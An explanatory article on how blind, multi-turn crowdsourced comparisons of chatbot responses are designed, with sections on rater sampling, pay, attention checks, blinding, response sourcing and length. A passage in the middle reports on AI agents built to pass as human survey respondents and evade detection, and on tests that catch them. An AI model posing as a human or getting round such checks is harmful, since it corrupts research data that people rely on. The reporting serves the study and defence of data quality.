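# Blind comparison of AI responses in multi-turn crowdsourced studies: design, rater justifications and reliability

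## How a blind comparison study works

A blind comparison study measures which AI responses people prefer. Researchers recruit people, called raters, show them responses from two or more language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and ask which response is better. The study is blind because raters aren't told which model wrote which response. A judgement between two responses, or between two whole conversations, is called a pairwise comparison. In a multi-turn study, raters keep talking to the models instead of judging a single reply. A turn is one message from the user and the response or responses to it. AI companies use the results of these studies to rank models and to train new ones.

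### One rater's session

Ruth is an invented rater, but each step of her session comes from a published study. Most of the steps follow HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*.

Ruth is 58, drives a bus in Leeds, and has an account with Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. She opens a study and reads a consent page explaining what the researchers will record and that she can stop at any time. She agrees and gives her age, ethnicity and politics. Some studies do much more at this stage. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gave people a short introduction to language models, discouraged them from using a chatbot to write their answers, and had them describe their values in their own words.

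Ruth then picks a topic. Petrova and colleagues let people talk about anything, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have two unguided conversations, two about their own values, and two about something controversial where they live. Ruth types that she cannot get to sleep after late shifts and does not want pills.

Ruth sees two responses side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The first is a list of nine tips, and the second contains two suggestions and a question about when her shift ends. She doesn't know which companies made the models, so her opinion of those companies cannot affect her judgment of the advice.

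Ruth replies that she finishes at half past midnight. The page has only one text box, and her message goes to both models, so A receives the answer to a question that only B asked. Each model also receives its conversation history (the earlier turns), which here consists of Ruth's first message and the model's own response to it. Petrova and colleagues chose a single box because, with two separate chats, Ruth would have asked A and B different things and been comparing two different conversations.

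Ruth can judge the models after three turns, the minimum. She chooses A, B or a tie on each of five criteria: how well the model handled the task, its style, how smoothly the conversation ran, trust and safety, and the overall winner. She chooses B overall but a tie on trust, because a chat about sleep gave her little evidence to judge it.

Last, she writes a justification for her choice: "B asked about my hours, A just gave me a list." This step comes from other studies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected a written reason for 44% of the choices in their dataset, Community Alignment. Kirk and colleagues asked for comments on the conversation as a whole, which averaged 29 words.

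A session like Ruth's takes about 15 minutes and gives the researchers a transcript, the names of the two models, five verdicts, a sentence of explanation and a few facts about Ruth. That is very little evidence about either model. Ruth may have preferred B because it is better or because she dislikes lists. Researchers need many more sessions, with other people and other topics, to begin to separate a model's quality from one rater's taste.

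### Why raters compare instead of scoring

The researchers could have asked Ruth to score each model out of 100, but people use such scales differently. Suppose a strict rater gives model X 60 and model Y 50, while a generous rater gives Y 85 and model Z 80. The averages are 60 for X, 67.5 for Y and 80 for Z, which puts Z first and X last. But the strict rater preferred X to Y and the generous rater preferred Y to Z, which suggests the opposite order. A comparison cancels out a rater's general strictness because it affects both responses equally.

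Kirk and colleagues, who used a scoring slider, acknowledge that scoring also demands more thought than comparison, adds noise to each person's answers, and makes answers less comparable between people. They chose it partly because scores can be converted into an ordering but not the reverse, and partly because a score can express how strongly a rater feels. A comparison produces the same record whether the rater is choosing between two dreadful responses or two excellent ones, so it can show that B beats A without showing whether B is good enough to use.

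To rank models, researchers need the model names and the verdict from Ruth's record, which show that B beat A once. They combine thousands of such results into a score for each model, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that predicts which of two models will win from the difference between their scores. To train models, developers need the text from the record. They use it to build a reward model, which is trained to give the response that raters chose a higher score than the one they rejected. Developers then train a chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

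A verdict on a whole conversation is more useful for ranking chatbots than for training a reward model, because it doesn't identify the response that won Ruth over. Zhang and colleagues had their raters choose a response at every turn, and suggest that reasons tied to a particular choice may be easier to use in training than comments on a whole conversation. The two uses also differ in whom mistakes affect, since a bad ranking misleads its readers, while flaws in a reward model carry over to every chatbot that developers train with it.

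### Reliability and validity

The trustworthiness of data from a blind comparison study depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Data are reliable to the extent that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid to the extent that they capture what the study is supposed to measure.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, word count is an almost perfectly reliable measure, because anyone who counts again will get the same number. But it is a poor measure of helpfulness, since long responses can be useless and users sometimes need only a short one. If a thousand raters always picked the longer response, their verdicts would be perfectly consistent, but the resulting ranking would order models by length.

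Rater reliability has two forms. Test-retest agreement is the share of comparisons on which a rater makes the same choice on a second occasion, and inter-rater agreement is the share on which different raters make the same choice. Low test-retest agreement is nearly always a problem, because a choice carries little information if the rater would reverse it on seeing the same two transcripts again. Low inter-rater agreement is harder to interpret, because raters may be careless or may want different things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues steered people towards contested subjects because they expected disagreement there and wanted to record it.

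### Where the method came from

Petrova and colleagues trace the practice of turning choices between pairs into a scale to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgement in 1927. Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from one moment to the next around a typical value. People will split almost evenly between two things with similar typical values, and nearly everyone will choose the same one if the values are far apart. The split therefore shows how far apart two things are on the scale, without anyone having to score them. An even split puts both at the same point. If the variation follows a bell curve and 84% of people choose the first, the first sits higher by about one standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

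Language-model developers adopted the method to train their systems. Zhang and colleagues cite three early examples. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had them rank responses to written instructions, and Bai and colleagues (2022) had them chat with a model and choose between two responses as they went. Ruth's session is close to the third example, which used a far smaller crowd. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in it.

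Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a wide public to the use of blind comparison for ranking models. Visitors to the site, rather than recruited raters, compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). The project got its own website in September 2024 (LMSys, 2024, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*), later traded as LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. It is now a company that sells detailed evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

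It is far larger than any recruited study. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. There is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations end without one. Anonymous votes still decided the site's main ranking in late November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese-language report on its tables. The report warns that the votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

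Petrova and colleagues raise other objections to open voting. Voters select themselves, they often judge after very little conversation, and a single vote combines everything they might care about into one answer. Studies that recruit participants try to fix some of these problems, but their samples are far smaller.

### Four studies

Much of the evidence below comes from four studies with recruited participants. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment (2025). Petrova and colleagues ran HUMAINE. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released OpenAI's CoVal in January 2026 to find out which values lie behind people's preferences.

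| Study | Who was recruited | What they saw | What they were asked | Live or pre-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries; 1,396 went on to hold conversations | Up to four responses, drawn from 21 models; in later turns, two from their favourite | Score each response on a slider, rate possible reasons, comment on the conversation | Live (8,011 conversations) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Four responses per turn, for two to four turns | Choose the best; explain some choices | Live, but with some preset opening messages (about 233,000 comparisons) |
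| HUMAINE | 23,404 people in the US and UK | Two of 28 models side by side, for at least three turns | Pick a winner or a tie on five questions | Live |
| CoVal | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four responses to each of up to 20 prompts | Rank the responses, rate six criteria, add their own if they wished | Pre-written |

In CoVal, unlike the other studies, raters judged responses to pre-written prompts from a hypothetical user and did not talk with a model themselves. Hitzig and colleagues could therefore put the same contested question to many people, which is difficult when everyone brings their own topic. But the raters had to imagine being the person who asked, whereas Ruth knows whether advice about her own shifts is useful to her.

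The studies also differ in what they compare. HUMAINE and the first turn of PRISM compare responses from different models. For Community Alignment and CoVal, researchers prompted models to produce responses that expressed different values or viewpoints. Raters' choices between those responses help show what people want, but they do not directly rank models.

Headline totals are misleading here as well. Petrova and colleagues report 119,890 judgements in HUMAINE, but each comparison produced five of them, so there were about 24,000 comparisons, only slightly more than one per participant. By contrast, the median rater made 67 choices in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. HUMAINE is therefore well suited to showing how groups of people differ, but not to showing whether any one person is consistent. Zhang and colleagues' paper on Community Alignment also includes a separate survey, in which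 the polling firm YouGov asked 15,000 people to choose among responses to preset prompts. Those people are not counted in Community Alignment's 3,603 raters.

HUMAINE's three authors all work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants and supplied the people for the study. Their argument against self-selected voters therefore also favors their employer's product. Their criticisms of open voting need support from researchers without a commercial interest, but this conflict is no reason to dismiss the findings, and they have published the full dataset for others to check.

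## Recruiting, paying and screening the raters

Researchers who recruit through a platform can only choose among people who have signed up. In July 2026, Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States, 53,500 in the United Kingdom and 12,800 in Canada (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside the US and UK are mostly in Europe and North America. Because these workers chose to join, usually for the money, even a random sample of them would not be a random sample of a country's population.

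### From a pool to a sample

Researchers start with eligibility filters. Workers fill in a profile with details such as their age, ethnicity and first language, and see only the studies their profile fits. Because some profiles were wrong or out of date, Kirk and colleagues ended up with participants from countries for which they had set up no study. Some people also lie to get in. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman found Facebook posts by people buying and selling worker identification numbers for MTurk, Amazon's older crowdwork platform. Litman concluded that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the fee.

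Next come quotas, which cap how many people from each group can take part. If the quotas copy the population's shares, so that a country with 20% of its adults over 65 gets a sample with 20% over 65, the sample is census-matched. When the quotas don't fill as planned, researchers can reweight the answers afterwards, which is called post-stratification. Suppose 100 raters compare models X and Y, and too few of them are over 55:

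| Age | Raters | Chose X | Share of the adult population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 80 | 44 (55%) | 60% |
| 55 and over | 20 | 8 (40%) | 40% |

X wins 52 to 48 in a simple count. Post-stratification weights each age group by its share of the population, which brings X's share to 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 40% = 49%, so Y wins narrowly. Each older rater gets a weight of 2 and each younger rater a weight of 0.75.

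This makes the result depend heavily on a few raters. Twenty people represent 40% of the population, and if two of them had chosen X instead of Y, X's share would have risen from 49% to 53%. Reweighting also can't correct for differences between older people on Prolific and other older people, who probably differ at least in how comfortable they are with computers.

Petrova and colleagues reweight HUMAINE by age, ethnicity and politics. They estimate how far each group's view of a model differs from the overall view, then average those differences using population shares. Because they add the three adjustments together, they assume that being over 55 changes Conservative and Labour voters' preferences by the same amount. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political weights must come from another source.

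### Three samples and what they paid

PRISM used census-matched samples only in the UK and the US, because they were unavailable elsewhere. These samples needed at least 300 people each and were matched only on age, ethnicity and gender. Both still differed somewhat from recent census figures, which the researchers partly corrected. For other countries, they ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of people and stopped the countries with the most Prolific workers from filling all the places. This made the sample more varied, but a few English-speaking Prolific users can't represent a country, and the whole sample still leaned White, Western and educated. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each.

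HUMAINE paid the same rate, or about £2.25 for a typical 15-minute session. Petrova and colleagues aimed for similar numbers of raters from each of 22 groups across the two countries: six defined by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. This makes sense when the aim is to compare groups, because a census-matched sample of 1,000 Britons would contain only a few dozen Green voters, too few to rank 28 models.

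For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used a data-labelling company that paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They wanted the raters to resemble each country's users of generative AI rather than its adult population, but they report that the sample missed this target. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 struggled so much with the software that staff had to help them by video call. The company also required all raters to know some English, because its auditors read the raters' explanations in English, and this made less educated people harder to find outside the US.

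Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment to fill the gaps, then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 raters as a subset within ten percentage points of its targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance the subset on education, and 41% of its American raters had at least some graduate schooling. They warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

None of the three teams paid comparable raters different rates, so we can't tell from their data whether raters on $28 an hour judge more carefully than raters on £9. Community Alignment also asked more of its raters, including ten practice tasks and written explanations in English. Higher pay may attract careful raters, but it also makes cheating more profitable. After allowing for length, Sehgal and colleagues still found that better-paid submissions on Prolific were more likely to involve help from a chatbot.

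### How the choice of raters changes the result

HUMAINE gives the clearest recent evidence that the choice of raters affects the results. Petrova and colleagues ranked the models separately for each demographic group and measured how far each model moved from its overall place. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and among Britons it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher as the raters' age rose, and came first among older raters in both countries. Older raters also called more ties than the youngest group, 12.5% against 9.7% on the overall comparison and 39% against 32% on how well the models handled the task.

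Ranks exaggerate differences when models are close together, and many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the movement must be noise. But the groups have similar amounts of data, between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons each. Noise should therefore inflate the three averages by similar amounts, which means the extra movement for age is probably real.

This difference may come from the topics raters chose rather than from their taste. HUMAINE's raters chose their own topics, and in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel. If a model is good at travel advice, older raters could rank it higher while judging by the same standards as everyone else. Kirk and colleagues warn about this problem in their own group comparisons. A developer trying to improve a chatbot would care which explanation is right, though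 someone choosing one for older users might not.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everybody. They drew groups from their UK and US samples and treated the model each group rated highest on average as its choice. Some groups were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random, and others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers then looked at how the rest of the population had rated the chosen model, and how often people had preferred it when they saw it.

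Smaller groups of raters were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that the population rated higher on average than mixed groups' choices, but that left non-white people worse off. No model would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular one in the US won only 45% of the time against three others, where chance would give 25%.

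PRISM's models date from 2023, so its findings about particular models are out of date. The size of the effect may have changed too, since a bad choice of model matters little if the candidates are all about equally good. But HUMAINE found age differences with much newer models, which suggests that raters of one age group would still choose poorly for another.

### People or sessions?

HUMAINE reports 23,404 participants and about 23,978 comparisons, which implies that nearly everyone took part only once. That is hard to reconcile with the study's design. Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, and people could enter every tournament they qualified for, at full pay each time. For example, a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could enter three. People could also return for later batches. If one participant in ten had done a second session, there would be over 2,300 more comparisons than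 participants, but there are only about 574 more.

Either almost nobody accepted the offer of more paid work, or the figure of 23,404 counts some people several times, once for each tournament they entered. The second seems more likely. 23,404 separate people would equal one in seven of the active workers Prolific had in the two countries in 2026, so HUMAINE would have needed a smaller share if some people were counted more than once.

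The statistical model behind the ranking adjusts for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics but not for the individual rater, so it treats three sessions by one person as if they came from three people. If repeat sessions were common, the published margins of error are too narrow, though the order of the AI models could still be right.

### Checking that raters make an effort

Researchers usually check whether raters are paying attention with an attention test, a question that anyone who reads it will get right. In Community Alignment's version, only one of the four responses had anything to do with the request. A rater might ask for a school science essay and see one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. These tests made up 9.4% of the practice tasks. Failing two disqualified a rater, and each batch of 500 had to pass 85% of its tests before starting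 the real work.

Such a test exposes people who click without reading. Raters who skim can still pass every test and then choose between real responses almost at random, because telling an essay from a recipe takes only a glance, while comparing two competent essays takes much longer.

Asking raters to explain their choices makes it harder for them to skim. During training, every rater in Community Alignment explained every choice, and auditors graded the explanations from a sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. At least 85% of the explanations had to be rated medium or high before a batch could move on. The audits continued during the main collection, and raters who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted text or seemed to be using AI were removed. Across all its checks, the project removed more than 350 people.

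An audit can identify raters who have no reason for a choice, but it is worse at identifying those who chose carelessly and made up a reason afterwards, because the auditor grades the explanation and has no correct choice to compare it with. It also favours people who write well in English, so a Brazilian rater with clear preferences and clumsy English could score worse than a careless rater who writes fluently.

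Petrova and colleagues instead used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to check each message as it came in for one-word messages, repeated pasting, sudden changes of subject and attempts to game the system. Raters whose messages were flagged got a warning with advice on how to do better, and were removed after a third warning. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

That low figure could mean that the raters were conscientious or that the monitor was lenient, and we can't tell which without a human check of the same conversations. The monitor also checked only what people typed, so it would miss a rater who held a thoughtful conversation and then picked the five verdicts at random. Short messages aren't always lazy. If a model asks Ruth, the bus driver from the first section, whether she drinks coffee on her shift, "yes" is a good answer. A rater who gets a warning for it may start writing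 longer messages than a real user would.

Mercer's Pew Research Center study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method reliably identifies them. Using several checks helps, but a rater who passes them all may still choose differently on another day.

### Automated raters

All these checks are designed to catch careless people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks work against human error, but language models can reliably follow complicated instructions. An AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, would easily pick the essay over the recipe.

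Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completed surveys as an invented person (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to OODA Loop's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

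In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying active on a platform. They distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that someone sends to a single survey, and an agent that runs its own account for months. Only the last could flood a platform without human help, and it would have to pass identity checks and avoid suspicious patterns across many studies. Westwood didn't test that, and also withheld the agent's code, so others can't repeat the work. The journal that published Westwood rejected the reply. Andrew Gordon, the HUMAINE co-author from Prolific, co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild used to advise the company.

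Both sides were arguing without good measurements. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) have since supplied them in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Several tests were unfair to humans, with more than 16% of the in-person group failing each one. Five tests worked well. The best analyzed typing, because agents type too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Others used questions that are easy for an AI and hard for a person, or instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

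Among the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 41% on MTurk and between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms. These failure rates can differ from the share of AI agents because some humans fail and some agents pass. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, Prolific's 6% implies that about 3.7% of its respondents were agents. If the tests catch only two thirds of agents, as they did when a person helped the agent ChatGPT Atlas, the estimate rises to 5.6%. But only 12 of 200 Prolific respondents failed, which is too few to show a statistical difference from the verified humans, so the true share of agents could also be close to zero.

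One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took humans about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues find this reassuring, but whether the agent loses money depends on the pay. It would also lose money on a £2.25 HUMAINE session, but at Community Alignment's lowest rate, 22.5 minutes of work earns $10.50, which would leave a profit. Well-paid rating work therefore needs identity checks more than a low-paying survey does.

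Another study found even less automation, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses at 12 recruitment companies but about 16% at a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific funded the work and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. An outside researcher consulted by Retraction Watch called it rigorous, and the independent results for Prolific are similar. Together, the two studies suggest that few of Prolific's respondents were machines in 2026.

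*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes Prolific's own safeguards, which include identity checks on new workers and an optional "authenticity check" that looks for AI agents during a study. If the check flags a submission, Prolific refunds the researcher double its cost in credit. Because the guarantee covers only the agents that Prolific's own check identifies, it doesn't show how many the check misses. It also applies only to studies that use certain survey tools, so PRISM, which ran on a custom chat page, wouldn't have qualified.

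### Raters who ask a chatbot

Identity checks don't catch a real person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. Sehgal and colleagues studied how often workers use ChatGPT in studies, using chat histories and work records shared by 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for help with a study at some point, but they had done so in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The rate didn't rise noticeably between December 2022 and February 2026, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

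The 1% could be too low, since most of these workers also used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group was a regular ChatGPT user. It also averages over every kind of study, whereas Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowdwork. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying isn't proof of cheating, since people also paste their own drafts, but the figure is high enough to worry about.

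In blind comparison studies, raters' verdicts are probably less likely to be chatbot-assisted than their written justifications, because clicking on a preferred response is quicker than asking a chatbot which one to prefer. Still, about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, and Prolific's detector for chatbot-assisted answers checks only open text. Workers also had little reason to fear rejection, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and broke a clear ban on AI in the instructions.

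A small share of chatbot verdicts does little harm to a ranking. If 1% of verdicts came from a chatbot that always chose model X, an even split between X and Y would become 50.5 to 49.5. If 41% did, it would become about 70 to 30. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. The MTurk average fell to 1.22 after the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test.

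### Finding copied verdicts when no answer is correct

A verdict is a single click, so it has no writing style to analyse, and there is no correct preference to check it against. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a rater's choices contain anything that a chatbot couldn't have supplied.

The researchers first get a chatbot's verdicts. They score a rater by how often the rater agrees with a colleague on the same comparison, minus how often the rater's verdict on one comparison matches the colleague's on an unrelated one. Suppose the chatbot chose response A in ten comparisons, and human raters agree that A is better in five of them and B in the other five. An honest rater agrees with the colleague every time on the same comparison but only about half the time on unrelated ones, so the score is 1 − 0.5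 = 0.5. A rater who copies the chatbot answers A all ten times and agrees with the colleague half the time either way, so the score is 0. A rater who clicks at random also scores about 0.

The team tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses by Prolific raters, after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4 or used a cruder trick. Given one honest rater and one cheat, the method scored the honest rater higher 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for counting how often raters agreed and 50% for guessing. The team treated all the original raters as honest, though some may not have been, so the real accuracy could be a little different.

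An 85% success rate is high enough to help estimate how contaminated a dataset is, but too low to justify refusing to pay a rater. The method is also reliable only if researchers use the same chatbot as the raters who cheated, and it can miss a rater who blends their own opinion with the chatbot's. Most importantly, it needs several people to judge the same comparison. Researchers could therefore use it on Community Alignment, where at least ten people judged each of thousands of preset prompts, but not on HUMAINE or PRISM, where every rater had a different conversation.

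Even with enough overlap, a low agreement score doesn't prove that a rater cheated, because unusual but sincere tastes can look like random clicking. Removing everyone with a low score would make the data look cleaner partly by discarding minority preferences, which PRISM and Community Alignment set out to record.

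## Choosing, hiding and ordering the responses

Even honest and attentive raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Researchers decide where to get the responses, which ones to compare, what to reveal about their authors and which one to show first. Any of these decisions can change a study's result even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

### Where the responses come from

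Petrova and colleagues got responses from HUMAINE's 28 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and left each model on its default settings. Their ranking therefore applies to the models as OpenRouter served them, and a model might have ranked differently with other settings.

Researchers who want training data can instead take several responses from one model. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same message can produce a different response each time. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. After the first turn in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues took two responses per turn from the model the rater had scored highest. These responses were more alike than responses from different models, and raters gave them closer scores. A choice between them can show which of two similar answers the rater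 prefers, but not which model is better.

Sometimes the samples are so similar that raters have little real choice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user writing, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four samples from OpenAI's GPT-4o began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A rater who would rather hear "do five minutes of work first" can't show that by choosing among them.

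Adding more models widens the range of values in the responses less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models with the 15,000 people in their YouGov survey on two of political scientists' scales of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on physical and economic security ("survival") to an emphasis on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In English, nearly all the models' answers fell towards the secular and self-expression ends, where only 41% of the people fell. On average, a set of four samples from one model included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range.

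For Community Alignment, the team therefore used negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write several responses at once "that represent diverse values". In tests with sets of four responses, this raised the share of sets that included a traditional response to 60%, and the share that included a survival response to 53%. Community Alignment's raters saw three of these varied responses and one ordinary response in the first turn, and four varied responses in each later turn, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

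Zhang and colleagues also tested whether varied responses make preferences easier to learn. They paired PRISM's opening messages with three sets of responses: ordinary samples from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and varied responses from Llama. GPT-4o did all the judging, without human raters. It first picked the responses that best fitted a given value, such as traditional values. The researchers used these picks to adapt two Llama models, by three kinds of training and by simply showing the model examples. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's, a test that a model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time.

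After training on ordinary samples, whether from one model or 21, the adapted models stayed close to chance. Zhang and colleagues report win rates of around 70 to 90% with varied responses. Individual results ranged more widely, from 43% to 68% with ordinary samples and from 55% to 96% with varied ones. Secular values, which the models already favoured, improved least. Contrary to the paper's claim that varied responses were better for every method and value, the smaller Llama won 43% of the time with varied responses and 49% with PRISM's originals when it saw examples of survival values without being trained on them.

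The judge's labels matched human labels on 86% of test comparisons for one scale and 78% for the other. Using the judge both to label the data and to score the results was still reasonable, because the question was whether a model could learn any consistent preference from each set of responses. The test doesn't show that training would recover human preferences equally well, since people are less consistent than a judge applying a single value. Zhang and colleagues tested only these two scales and acknowledge that the method may work less well for other preferences.

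Varied responses also have drawbacks. A rater may choose an answer that no chatbot would normally give, which is one reason these choices can't be used to rank chatbots. The range of responses also depends on Llama, and raters will never see a viewpoint that it leaves out.

### Which responses meet

Researchers who rank models must also decide which ones to compare with each other. The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena did this. Each model is then compared with a similar mix of opponents, so even raw win percentages can be compared fairly.

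Random pairing needs many raters, however. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, so its roughly 24,000 comparisons would give each pair only about 63. Within a single demographic group's tournament, each pair would get five to seven. Many of those comparisons would match a very good model with a poor one, with a predictable result.

Petrova and colleagues instead used an adaptive method based on TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers designed for online games. The method estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, updates both after each comparison, and chooses pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a comparison gives about the gap between two models is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first model's chance of winning. A comparison between evenly matched models (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) therefore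 gives nearly three times as much information as one that the stronger model wins 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09).

A drawback of adaptive pairing is that some models face stronger opponents than others. A strong model that mostly faces other strong models might win 52% of its comparisons, and so might a mediocre model that mostly faces mediocre ones. Raw win percentages therefore become misleading, and the ranking depends on a statistical model to adjust for the strength of opponents. Adaptive pairing also gives raters harder choices. HUMAINE's raters called a tie on the overall comparison 10% of the time, and they would probably have done so less often with random pairs.

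Researchers can also choose pairs for practical reasons, such as speed. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers through a code editor extension that offered two suggestions for the next piece of code. Programmers could ignore both and keep typing, and they did so more often when the suggestions took longer to arrive. The researchers therefore favoured faster pairs, but kept enough randomness that slower ones still appeared. This cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07, but slow models appeared less often, so their scores rested on fewer votes. Slow responses are less of a problem with paid raters, who have a reason to wait.

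### Hiding the author

Neutral labels such as "Model A" are easy to add to a blind comparison, but people can often still recognise a model from clues in its responses.

The most obvious clue to a model's identity is its name appearing in a response, perhaps because the rater asked for it. Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, and its ranking excludes votes from conversations in which those names appear. A study with recruited raters can apply the same filter, but it loses some data.

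Style is harder to remove. Suppose Ruth, the bus driver from the first section, uses ChatGPT at home and is used to its responses ending with an offer of more help. She might choose a response that ends the same way because it feels familiar, even if she couldn't name the model. In 2023, 84% of PRISM participants had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product.

Refusals are also a clue to which model wrote a response, because some companies' models decline more requests than others. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered a response's score, and that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it less. The lower scores alone don't show that blinding failed, because a rater might mark down a refusal for being unhelpful rather than for sounding like a company they distrust.

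Researchers could check the blinding by asking raters, after their verdict, to guess which model wrote each response. If raters guessed no better than chance, recognition could hardly have affected the results. Petrova and colleagues report no such check for HUMAINE.

Speed can reveal a model's identity even when its text doesn't. HUMAINE displayed responses as the models produced them, so raters could see which was faster. Showing speed makes sense because it matters to real users, but it also depends on how busy the company's servers are. HUMAINE's pilot study asked about speed separately, but the main study did not, so a rater annoyed by a slow model could only express it through another verdict, such as the one on how smoothly the conversation ran.

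Chi and colleagues avoided this by holding back both code suggestions until the slower one was ready. Kirk and colleagues also showed only finished responses, because some of their models couldn't display text as they wrote it. They dropped any response that took more than 30 seconds, which introduced a different distortion because a model that was too slow was left out of the comparison instead of being counted as the loser.

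### Controlling length

The length of a response is a clue to which model wrote it and may also influence the rater's verdict. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to keep its responses to 50 words or fewer, to stop length from affecting preferences and to spare participants from reading up to four long answers at a time.

Raters may not read long responses to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Raters often skipped the ends of responses, especially of those they went on to reject. Many raters may therefore miss an error in the last paragraph of a long response.

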